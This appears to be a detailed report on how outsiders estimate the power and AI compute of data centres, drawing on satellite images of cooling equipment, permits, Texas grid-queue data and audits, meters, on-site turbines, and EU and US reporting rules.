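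One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document gives the capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversions, three gallons a minute make one cooling-tower ton, and a ton is 4,396 W of heat:

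144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, a close match for a measurement from a photograph. But the conversion assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) as it passes through the tower. If it cools by half as much, the same flow removes half the heat. The permit therefore confirms the towers' nominal size but gives little information about how much heat Google's computers produce.

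Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building. The cooling-tower formula would give 175 MW with an overhead of 1.2, the highest that the institute's usual assumptions for Google allow. The profile does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, may run them with a smaller drop in temperature, or may have left room for chips that need more power. If all three working buildings had the same towers, the formula would put the site at 526 MW, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 237 MW.

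### How large the errors are

Epoch AI could compare the model with a known cooling capacity in only two cases, and the estimates were almost exactly right in both. Elsewhere it has used other reference values, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the model's results fall between 77% and 118% of these. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its IT-power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If so, when the estimate is 100 MW, there is a one-in-five chance that the true value is below 71 MW or above 140 MW.

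In theory, the error could reach a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how the operator runs it. TechSpot reports that the amount depends partly on fan speed, which a still image does not show. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors this large in practice.

The range of 77% to 118% probably understates the model's error. The largest error was higher before the institute tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, so the range partly reflects how well the model fits sites for which the institute already had figures. Some of those figures were themselves estimates. The model is likely to be less accurate for a site with an unfamiliar cooling design, so the factor of 1.4 is safer to use.

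The two Colossus sites show roughly how accurate the model is for large projects. At Colossus 2, the estimate from visible cooling was about 10% below the company's own figures. For Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists quotes a range of 200 to 500 MW from Epoch AI's calculations, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The range includes the published figure but is too wide to be much of a test. The federation's author had worked on Epoch AI's data-centre project, so her favourable view of the method is not an independent review.

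The worst known failure came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which also look like boxes with round fans on top when seen from above. Towers remove far more heat per fan because they evaporate water. By the model's figures, one tower fan at Omaha handles as much heat as about nine complete air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, based on the chiller count and estimated 200 MW from Ontiveros and colleagues. The analysts caught the mistake because the result was so implausible, and they might have missed it if the building had been larger or the error smaller.

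Amazon's standard data centre, by contrast, has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI says its model does not cover such buildings. This gap is serious because Amazon is among the largest builders. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 comes second, although its estimated computing capacity is larger. For standard Amazon buildings, analysts must rely on permits, company statements and comparison with similar sites.

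### Huawei's Horinger campus

Horinger is harder to assess than Omaha because outsiders have less paperwork to check against the images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models, so a large part of the campus is probably for AI. The images show which buildings are finished and which appear to be running.

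| Building | What the images show | Start of operation | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coloured fringes on some fans in June 2025; vapour in March 2026 | June 2025 | 42 MW |
| 4 | A crane and no vapour in March 2026; fringes and parked cars in May | May 2026 | 45 MW |
| 5 | Unfinished work near the generators in May 2026; fringes in August | August 2026 | 83 MW |
| 2 | Complete in June 2026, with construction equipment around it | Late December 2026 (expected) | 46 MW |

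Each building's start date is the date of the first image that shows signs of operation, so the real start may have been earlier. Building 1 was already structurally complete in February 2025, and Building 4 could have started at any time between early March and mid-May 2026. The signs are also weak evidence of how full a building is. Fans turn when only some of the servers are running, or when engineers are testing the cooling, but Epoch AI counts a building's whole estimated capacity from its start date.

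Starting from the cooling towers, Cottier and Bye estimate that the AI part of the campus could have up to 286 MW of IT power. The Spanish technology site Xataka, which describes the longer version of their study, attributes this capacity to four densely cooled buildings, including the one that had not yet started.

Epoch AI then reduces the capacity of every building to 76%. This is the reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. For the four buildings it gives

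286 MW × 0.76 = 217 MW

which matches the 216 MW that the institute expects when Building 2 opens.

#### Substation and generators

Xataka reports a substation of 304 MW and backup generators of 230 MW, which provide two other ways to check the power estimate. It is unclear which buildings each serves. If the substation is the only source of power for all four, it could support 217 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4, or 253 MW at 1.2. To support 286 MW, the campus would need a PUE of 1.06, lower than the 1.09 that Google averaged across its data centres in 2025.

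The 217 MW figure closely matches the corrected estimate but probably doesn't confirm it, because engineers normally design a substation for full racks. It should instead be compared with 286 MW, which is too high on these assumptions. If full capacity is 217 to 253 MW, 76% of it would be 165 to 192 MW for the four buildings, 11–24% below Epoch AI's figure. That gap is still well within the cooling model's normal error, and the campus may have another connection to the grid.

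Substations can be informative when the supplier confirms how much power they provide. At Colossus 1, the local utility had given one substation's capacity as 150 MW, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred that another of about the same size could supply as much. The utility's announcements support this inference. No comparable statement is known for Horinger.

The generators are weaker evidence. Epoch AI notes that operators often design them to carry a site's full load, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have less backup than this. A total of 230 MW is therefore consistent with a site of roughly this size or a considerably larger one.

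#### From power to chips

To convert power into computing capacity, Epoch AI assumes that the buildings contain Ascend 910Cs and some older 910Bs, based on which chips were available when each building opened. Xataka puts the numbers at about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B. Dividing the three operating buildings' 170 MW by these 113,000 chips gives 1,504 W per chip, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1,456 W for a system of 910Cs. The total capacity is about 81,000 H100e.

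Huawei could have supplied these chips, since the 910Cs at Horinger would be 16% of those that Patel and colleagues expected it to make in 2025. A wrong guess about the chips would matter more at a site whose owner is less certain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It assumes that the site's 221 MW supply 910Cs with a total capacity of 123,000 H100e. If the chips were Nvidia GB200s, the same power would support about 267,000 H100e, and the building would look the same in an image.

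The chips at Horinger are almost certainly Huawei's, but the model is uncertain. Building 5 opened in August 2026, when Huawei was already selling its newer 950 series. Epoch AI projects that the next building, which is to use the new chips, will have only 37,000 H100e at 135 MW. That is 274 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 480 in Building 5. If Building 5 also holds 950-series chips with the lower ratio, it has about 23,000 H100e instead of 40,000.

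The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Capacity of the three operating buildings |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 81,000 H100e |
| Cooling model wrong by a factor of 1.4 | 58,000–113,000 H100e |
| Rack occupancy of 50% or 100% | 53,000–107,000 H100e |
| 950-series chips in Building 5 | 64,000 H100e |

The occupancy correction is the weakest step. It changes the estimate by about as much as the cooling model's likely error, but has much less evidence behind it. Analysts have compared the cooling model with real equipment elsewhere, while the 76% occupancy figure is an average for a whole district that includes other operators. Huawei makes the chips, so it could have filled its flagship campus first. But a building that opened only in August could be half empty.

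Wider evidence on whether Chinese data centres stand empty is mixed. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 1,000 facilities and call the common view that they are empty a lazy assumption. Tom's Hardware, however, points out that China can build the shell of a 1 GW data centre much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Both could be true if older buildings are full of ordinary servers while new AI halls still lack accelerators.

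Cottier and Bye's main comparison holds despite these uncertainties. They estimate that Horinger has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If every rack were full and the cooling model's estimate were too low by a factor of 1.4, Horinger would have about 149,000 H100e, or 13% of Colossus 2. The images are good enough to show that the American site has several times more capacity, but not whether Huawei has 60,000 or 100,000 H100e at Horinger.

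### Who can buy images

Almost anyone can order a satellite image. Epoch AI buys most of its high-resolution images through SkyWatch, a marketplace that sells existing images and arranges for satellites to take new ones. The suppliers include Airbus and Vantor. Prices range from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a recent high-resolution image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars.

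A newspaper or a residents' group can afford one image, but frequent monitoring is expensive. A monthly image of each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's overview would cost about $1.2 million a year at $1,000 an image. Epoch AI's profile of Horinger therefore uses seven high-resolution images and its profile of Omaha uses five, with free Sentinel-2 images filling some of the gaps between them. Cloud widens these gaps in wet regions such as Malaysia and its neighbours.

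Drones fly below the clouds and cost less per picture, but the operator needs to be close to the site and have permission to fly there. That is much easier in Tennessee than in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI lists drone images among its sources for Colossus 2 but not for Horinger. Outsiders often have the fewest kinds of image for the sites that American officials most want to understand.

### How design affects visibility

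Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argues that the equipment needed to cool billions of dollars' worth of computers is hard to hide. This is true of most large AI sites, but owners have considerable freedom in how they cool them. SemiAnalysis notes that each of the biggest cloud companies has taken a different approach. They choose designs for cost, climate and water supply, and any effect on outside observers is incidental.

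Liquid cooling is changing which cooling equipment is visible in images. ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, describes plates that carry liquid directly over the chips as the dominant approach for AI. Because these plates can work with warm water, a site may need no chillers and can release its heat through dry coolers, in which fans blow air over pipes. Dry coolers are still large and visible, but an analyst who took them for evaporative towers would repeat the Fairwater mistake, and a model based on chillers would not apply to them.

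Epoch AI expects Amazon's design without obvious fans to become less practical as racks use more power, which would make new Amazon buildings easier to measure. Other design changes may make sites harder to measure. Envision's Galaxy campus in Ulanqab uses one water loop for both liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers and so needs no conventional central chiller plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. SemiAnalysis's researchers visited the campus in September 2026 and reported that Envision had built the first 120 MW of the 800 MW of IT capacity planned by the end of 2027. If this is the 2 GW campus that Envision had announced a month earlier, 6% of the announced capacity was complete.

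## Permits, grid requests and electricity data

Even when a data centre has no visible cooling equipment, its developer needs an electricity supply and permission to build, use water and run generators. The applications often include a figure in megawatts, which an image cannot provide. But most of them record what a developer wants permission to do, sometimes years ahead, and developers often ask for much more than they build.

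### What permits disclose

American authorities usually require several permits for a data centre, and many publish the documents online. If the developer gets a tax reduction, the agreement is often public too.

| Document | What it can disclose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Air-quality permit | Number and capacity of generators and turbines; often the site plan, address and owner | Sets a maximum that the developer may never install |
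| Building permit | Location, floor area, number of buildings | Plans change after approval |
| Water permit | Flow of cooling water | Depends on the cooling design as well as the computers |
| Tax agreement | Promised investment, jobs and completion dates | Promises may be minimums or political targets |

Epoch AI considers permits among the most reliable sources on future plans. Permits can also give the exact address of a site that the press has placed only in a city or county. Coverage is uneven because local governments differ in what they publish, and countries differ even more. Permits therefore help most in the United States, where outsiders already have the most other evidence.

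For estimating power, the air permit is usually the most useful. Nearly every data centre has diesel generators in case its main supply fails, and because diesel engines pollute the air, the permit lists how many there are and how large. If the owner wants them to carry the whole site, then

peak facility power ≈ number of generators × capacity of each

A permit that lists 50 generators of 3 MW each, or 150 MW in total, implies 107 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4. If ten of the generators are spares, the site has only 86 MW of IT power. If instead there are no spares and the generators back up only half the load, it has 214 MW. The largest AI sites are the most likely to have only partial backup, possibly because a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power cut. An analyst who relies on generators alone will therefore tend to underestimate these sites.

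The usual remedy is to compare several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power, based on evidence such as direct reports, cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. That comes to about 1.2 GW for all eight buildings, with a range of 1.1 to 1.5 GW.

### Amazon's gas plant in West Texas

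By early 2026, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality had given the developer Pacifico Energy an air permit for a complex of gas plants and data centres in Pecos County. Pacifico called it the largest such permit in the country, according to The Texas Tribune's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026). The University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* reports that the permit covers 7.65 GW of gas-fired generation on a single ranch. It also allows up to 33 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions a year. Outsiders could learn the plants' location, type and maximum size from the permit, but not whose computers they would power.

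Cleanview linked the project to Amazon in August. It says the identification took only a few hours, but the work relied on a tracker that its staff had spent two and a half years compiling from building permits, utility filings and other documents. Within days, an Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the company would pay the full cost of the power (Webb 2026, *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*). The permit had been public for about half a year by then.

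At a PUE of 1.2, a load of 7.65 GW would mean 6.4 GW of IT power, about 40% of the combined total for all 99 sites in Epoch AI's overview. This is an upper limit, because an off-grid plant needs spare turbines and Amazon does not have to use everything the permit allows. If one in five turbines is a spare, the figure falls to 5.1 GW. In February 2026 the same regulator approved 90 gas turbines for Fermi's Project Matador. The law centre calls this the country's second-largest permit of its kind. A month later Fermi applied for another five gigawatts, although it had no tenant and had not started constructing a data-centre building.

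Developers can also make a project look smaller than it is by splitting it across several minor permits, which can be easier to get than one major permit because regulators examine large polluters more closely. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told The Texas Tribune that the expansion of the Abilene campus "should have been rolled into one permit". A researcher who assumes that one minor permit covers the whole site will greatly underestimate its capacity.

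### Requests to connect to the grid

Developers must ask the local utility or grid operator for a connection before they can draw power from the grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, publishes the total of these large-load requests. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state senators, put the total at about 474 GW in June 2026, up from the 410 GW Vegas reported in late March. Data centres made up roughly 90% of the June total. Record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 GW.

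The data-centre share, about 427 GW, cannot all be real. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, it would cost nearly $13 trillion to build and equip. At a PUE of 1.4, it would power about 146 million GB200 GPUs, equal to 25 years of Nvidia's output at the rate expected for 2026.

Grid connection requests from large electricity users also surged in Great Britain, from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, which is more than twice the country's peak demand. Actual construction plans are unlikely to have tripled in those seven months.

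A developer who wants one data centre may request grid connections in several places and build wherever it can connect first. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The law covers only duplicates within Texas, so a developer need not disclose requests in other states, such as Ohio or Virginia.

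ERCOT's process for studying requests gave developers more reason to apply early, in several places and for many megawatts, because nobody could reserve capacity. ERCOT examined each project separately, and a new request could invalidate earlier studies for the same part of the grid. Projects that had not yet connected then had to be studied again, which could add years. ERCOT is replacing this process with joint studies of many projects, beginning with a group it calls Batch Zero.

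The table shows how little of the queue has started operating. The July totals are from Vegas, whose breakdown adds up to slightly more than the June figure. The March totals are from lli-radar, a website that compiles ERCOT's slides.

| Large loads in Texas | Date | GW |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | July 2026 | 498 |
| Eligible for Batch Zero | July 2026 | 205 |
| Approved to start drawing power | March 2026 | 9.0 |
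| Seen operating | March 2026 | 3.9 |

The website divides operating load by requested load and gets 0.9%. Most of the developers have asked for connection dates in later years, so this figure is not a completion rate. A fair measure of completion would include only projects whose start date has passed.

ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) does this. It looked first at projects without a signed contract that utility executives had vouched for in letters. Of the load due to start in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. Data centres due between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the power that their developers had requested. ERCOT multiplied the two, so for planning purposes a 100 MW data centre counted as

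100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW

The multiplication is sound if the 49.8% covers only data centres that had connected. If it also includes projects that never connected, the formula counts their absence twice. Some of the missing load was probably late rather than cancelled, and a new data centre can take years to fill with equipment. For these reasons, 27.6% may be too low for the projects ERCOT studied.

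This percentage is almost certainly too high for the whole queue. Applied to all 427 GW of requests, it would give 118 GW, still more than the record demand of the entire Texas grid. The percentages were based on projects that utility executives had vouched for, while more than half of the load in the July queue lacked even a qualifying study.

According to S&P Global, a 2023 state law required ERCOT to use forecasts based on what utilities attested, so it had to ask regulators for permission to reduce them. The problem came back in 2026, when the preliminary forecast from utilities' data reached 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, four times the present record. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT told regulators it had concerns about using these figures. ERCOT proposed either scaling them down by the share of computing projects that had started on time, or counting only the large loads in Batch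 Zero. After 2026, a large load will enter the forecast only if its developer has signed a connection agreement.

### Deposits and stricter rules

To enter Batch Zero, a developer must show control of a site, supply a technical model of the load and post security of $50,000 per megawatt. The security for a 1 GW data centre is $50 million, which is a lot for a speculator with an option on some land but only about 0.17% of the cost of building and equipping the data centre.

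The rules sharply reduced the amount of requested capacity that counted as likely. Oncor, a Texas utility, had 298 GW of requests in mid-2026, according to Utility Dive. It had included about 127 GW in its forecast to ERCOT, and about 44 GW, or 15% of the requests, qualified for Batch Zero. Some of the other 254 GW may still be real projects, because a developer also missed the batch if ERCOT had not reviewed a qualifying study by 10 July, and ERCOT allowed no extensions.

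There is less evidence that the rules discouraged new requests. Oncor's total rose by 9 GW in the quarter in which ERCOT settled the criteria, and the state's total rose by 64 GW between March and June. New Project Media's *Developers are stuck in financing limbo as Batch Zero process halts* reports that private investors who could afford the deposit backed most of the Batch Zero projects. The deposit therefore removes applicants without money, but a well-funded developer without a customer can still pay for a place and may think it a reasonable bet.

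Senate Bill 6's disclosure rules apply only to loads of 75 MW or more. Exempting smaller projects matters little for the total. In April ERCOT knew of 157 applicants that wanted between 25 and 75 MW, which together could add up to 12 GW at most.

### The 2026 audit

In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped approvals of new grid connections for data centres until ERCOT had audited the projects. ERCOT had planned similar checks for later in the process. According to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*, developers must show leases or purchase agreements for land, and orders or delivery schedules for equipment that takes months or years to obtain. ERCOT staff also visit sites that are due to connect soon.

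A transformer order is a much better test of a developer's intent than a deposit, because it is expensive and specific, and few developers would order one just to keep a place in a queue. ERCOT also intended to ask a sample of developers for their agreements with end users, to see which of their projects have a customer.

The threat of disqualification seems to have made developers cooperate. State agencies sent data centres a survey about water use in April, and only 28 companies had replied by August. By early December, 95% of the projects in the audit had answered ERCOT's questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT was due to report its findings on 10 December.

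The public will see much less than ERCOT does. ERCOT asked developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and only six had agreed by 3 December. It then offered to publish each project's county instead of its coordinates. It will not name the projects that refuse. Those that agree will hardly be typical, since a developer with a customer, a site and modest water use has the least to lose from publication.

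The quality of the answers will also vary. ERCOT can check a purchase order, but state regulators have conceded that they have no explicit authority over matters such as water, noise and tax incentives, and must rely on what developers volunteer, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). The firm has set up a trade association for data-centre companies, but the industry would have little reason to invent this concession.

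The politics of the audit also affected permit data. In September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, and the regulator resumed normal reviews in mid-November. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found some permits going through during the pause, and that the regulator then shut down its electronic filing system and required paper applications. The number of permits issued in Texas would therefore dip that autumn even if developers' plans had not changed.

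### What meters could show

Electricity meters measure how much power a site draws, so their readings could replace several assumptions in earlier estimates. At Horinger, for example, a few months of readings would show whether the buildings are nearly full or half empty. The utility, its customer and, in some places, the grid operator have these readings, but they rarely publish them for a single site.

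ERCOT's *February TAC Report* (2026) measures the power drawn by the large loads it has approved in two ways. It adds up each site's highest draw during the month to estimate how much approved load is now operating. It also gives the highest combined draw at any one moment, 3,846 MW, which is what the grid has to supply. The sum is the better guide to installed capacity because sites can peak at different times. If one site peaks at 100 MW in the morning and another at 100 MW at night, the sum of their peaks is 200 MW, but their joint peak may be only 150 MW.

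Neither measure isolates AI, because large loads include cryptocurrency miners and factories. Breakdowns by category would help, but ERCOT merges any category with fewer than five customers. If it published a total for two data centres, each owner could subtract its own use and learn the other's. As AI campuses grow larger and fewer companies can afford them, this rule hides more of their capacity.

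A meter reading for one site would not show which type of chip is installed there, and a low reading could mean that chips are missing or idle.

### Turbines on site

A grid meter misses any electricity that a data centre generates for itself. If a site uses 500 MW and its own turbines supply 400 MW, the meter records only 100 MW. The Texas Tribune describes a "shadow grid" of gas plants for data centres in Texas, including a 366 MW plant for Meta in El Paso and a 2.5 to 5 GW complex that Chevron is planning in the Permian Basin. Abbott's pause excluded data centres that do not need the grid and those in parts of Texas that ERCOT does not serve, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). El Paso is one of those parts, so ERCOT's figures would exclude Meta's site there even if it drew all its power from the grid.

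Air permits provide some of the missing information, but a company can install turbines before it has a permit. xAI placed turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run them as temporary equipment for up to a year without a permit. An analyst therefore has to count separately the turbines on the site, those the regulator has approved for the long term, and those the company is renting until it replaces them.

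Photographs showed 35 turbines at Colossus 1 in spring 2025, when xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. The county health department did not grant the permit until July. An analyst relying on the application would have undercounted the turbines by more than half. By October the number of turbines had fallen to 12, but the local utility could supply power in their place, so the drop did not show that the site had lost computing capacity.

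In 2025, xAI had 1,140 MW of turbines on order from Solaris, almost exactly what Colossus 2's 946 MW of IT power would need at a PUE of 1.2. At a PUE of 1.4, the site would need about 1,320 MW. The match at 1.2 may be luck, since the orders covered all of xAI's sites and would leave no spare turbines. The orders are better evidence of the scale of xAI's plans than of the load at one site.

### National and world totals

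The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. Few countries record data centres as a separate group of customers, so the agency models these totals from estimates of how many servers are in use and how much power they and their cooling draw. The totals include the servers that run ordinary websites, email and company databases.

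Chip sales give a rough estimate of AI's share of the IEA's total. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had on average about 15 million H100e during 2025, which would need roughly 20 GW including the data centres around the chips. If they drew 60–80% of that on average, they used 105–140 TWh in the year, or 22–29% of the total. The share was probably somewhat lower because some of the chips were still waiting to be installed. Because this estimate is based on chip sales, it cannot be used to check the sales figures independently.

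Models of individual companies' electricity use depend even more on assumptions. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to extract investment and location data from company reports, policy documents and news. They estimate that the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple used 118 TWh in 2024 and will use 239 to 295 TWh in 2030. The 2030 range comes from three assumed rates of expansion (15%, 25% and 35%), so it is a poor guide to the model's overall error. One author works for Meta. The study includes Apple, a minor builder of AI data centres, but omits xAI.

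### Who gains from a high figure

A developer may have reason to give the grid operator a high figure, to keep room for growth, and the air regulator a low one, to avoid a strict review. But if the developer still needs a tenant, a very large permit can help attract one. Pacifico promoted its permit as the country's largest.

Regulated utilities earn a return on what they invest in power lines and substations, so a long queue of requests helps them justify spending and impress shareholders. Oncor's chief executive described "really strong growth" when he gave analysts the 298 GW figure, but the company's $47.5 billion investment plan included no spending on the Batch Zero projects. A utility's committed spending is better evidence of what it expects than the number of requests it has received.

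Grid operators and their regulators have been more sceptical. Vegas said in April 2026 that the forecast was higher than the growth he expected. Kern reports that Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's utility commission, said "a lot of that load will not actually come here". ERCOT does not earn a return on new lines, but it would get much of the blame for blackouts, so it has a reason to overestimate demand. That makes its argument for a lower forecast more convincing.

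Cities and counties look forward to tax revenue. Abilene's sales tax revenue through May was up 34% from the previous year, and Oracle's representatives say the city will collect about $30 million a year even after the tax reduction. They also promise 1,000 long-term jobs, but *The Texas Tribune* put the number needed to run the campus at about 100. Officials who have given up tax revenue to attract a project have an incentive to repeat the higher number.

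## Government surveys, reporting laws and public rankings

In the Texas audit, officials asked operators detailed questions, and nearly all the operators answered. Other authorities ask for less or keep most of the answers secret, and hardly any ask how many AI chips a company has.

| Who collects | What | AI chips | Public for single sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Power, energy, water and server capacity of data centres | No | No |
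| US Energy Information Administration | Energy use of buildings, with pilot surveys of data centres | No | No |
| US Commerce Department (2024 proposal) | Location and computing power of large clusters | Only as total computing power | No |
| China's industry ministry | Computing power | Only as a national total | No |
| Top500 | Measured speed of supercomputers | Type named, if the machine has any | Yes |

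### The European Union's database

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires every operator of a data centre with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report yearly. That much power supports only about 240 GB200 GPUs, so any large AI site is far above the threshold. The reports go into a European database, either directly or through a national scheme.

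The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), an industry group, counts 31 items in each report. Seven describe the site, including its name, operator and location. Eighteen cover energy and the environment, such as IT power, floor area, electricity and water. The other six are about data traffic and the capacity of servers and storage.

No item covers the number or model of AI chips. The closest item is server capacity, the sum of the servers' scores on SERT, a standard test of server efficiency. Operators may take the score from a table of central processors, so a server with eight GPUs could get the same score as one with none. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by outside consultants, acknowledges that the measure may not capture the performance of GPU servers.

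The IT power figure is more useful because it normally covers installed equipment rather than what the building could support. But it is an annual average, so a site that grew from 100 MW to 300 MW on 1 July would report 200 MW.

Officials could also use the reports to find likely AI sites. The median data centre in the study has 1,287 kW of IT power and 1,593 square metres of computer rooms, or roughly 0.8 kW per square metre. SemiAnalysis's rule for very dense AI buildings is about 1 GW in two million square feet, or more than 5 kW per square metre of the whole building. A site with several times the usual power density is therefore probably full of accelerators, though officials could not tell which ones from the density.

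#### Who reported, and how accurately

In the first round, 770 data centres reported, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. The rate varied widely between countries.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |

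The 35% is not a true compliance rate, because only 608 of the 770 data centres that reported were known to exceed 500 kW, and nobody knows how many of the 2,199 do. The estimate of 2,199 also comes partly from a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily. The missing reports matter more for AI than the percentage suggests, because a single large campus can have more computing capacity than hundreds of small sites. Only 55 of the data centres that reported had more than 10 MW.

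Some of the numbers are clearly wrong. The consultants checked whether the participating data centres' figures were plausible and rated 77% of the centres as reliable. Many of the others had figures that implied either almost no use or more hours of full-load operation than the 8,760 in a year.

The averages have the same problem. Mean IT power was 17.1 MW per site, but IT equipment used a mean of 15.5 GWh of electricity, equivalent to a steady 1.8 MW. Servers rarely run at a tenth of their rated power, so a few operators probably entered power in the wrong unit. Multiplying mean IT power by about 750 sites gives nearly 13 GW, more than the EUDCA figure of 10.5 GW that Enlit's *Europe’s data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion* reports for the whole of Europe in 2023, the year the first reports covered. The median is much more believable, but multiplying it by the number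 of sites doesn't give a total.

#### Secrecy about single sites

The public can see totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The highest size category is "more than 10 MW", so an 11 MW site and a 1 GW campus are grouped together. Averages for a size category or type of data centre appear only if the group contains at least three sites, but the regulation sets no such minimum for a country's total power and energy. Malta had one reporting data centre, so its national total would be that site's figure.

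Otherwise, the Commission and national governments must keep all information about individual data centres confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, secured this clause. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, the two proposed identical amendments and the Commission copied them into the law. DIGITALEUROPE's position paper (2024) also asked authorities to erase the reported data within two years to prevent disclosure of confidential business information.

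Companies have a reason for secrecy, because a rival that knew a site's installed power each year could work out how fast its owner was expanding. But in the United States, outsiders can already learn much of this from permits and satellite images. The clause also covers water use and waste heat, not only power. The Netherlands has published individual reports, according to the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research and certification company. This makes it harder to argue that every figure must remain secret.

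Secrecy has also failed to reassure operators. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) says that worries about confidentiality compromised the second round of reporting too. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove the clause, according to Joyner and Schmidt's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (2026).

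A planned energy label could make part of the database public. Under a draft from the European Commission (2026), the label would show each data centre's name, type, operator and location. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* describes a revised draft of July 2026 that would make the label mandatory. Even without power figures, a public list of named sites would spare researchers much of the searching they now do with satellite images.

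### American surveys and an abandoned rule

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, collects monthly data from utilities on electricity sales to broad groups of customers. Most data centres fall into the commercial group, with shops and offices. The agency's 2018 survey of commercial buildings put stand-alone data centres in an "other" category that also contained aircraft hangars and crematoria. In March 2026 the EIA announced pilot surveys of data centres' energy use in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia.

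The EIA has already tried to survey a similar industry, cryptocurrency mining. In January 2024 it estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity. To narrow that range, it obtained emergency approval for a mandatory survey of miners, which let it skip the usual public comment period. The Texas Blockchain Council and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued in February, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the survey. The EIA then dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

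The dispute was largely about the emergency procedure, and the agency remained free to propose a survey in the normal way, so the case is weak evidence that American law forbids such surveys. It does show that a well-funded industry can stop one within weeks if the agency rushes the procedure, and AI companies have much more money than cryptocurrency miners.

The Commerce Department came closer to asking companies directly about computing capacity in September 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from companies with very large AI models or computing clusters. The proposal implemented an executive order by President Biden that required companies to report the location and computing power of each such cluster. The threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity, on machines joined by a fast network. The bureau expected no more than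 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

The proposal did not specify which number format to use when counting operations. A company would have reached the threshold with about 51,000 H100s if it counted 8-bit operations, or 101,000 if it counted 16-bit ones. It could also have stayed below the threshold by building several smaller clusters without fast links between them, though that would have made it harder to train a large model. xAI's Colossus 1, at 276,000 H100e, would have been well above the threshold in either format.

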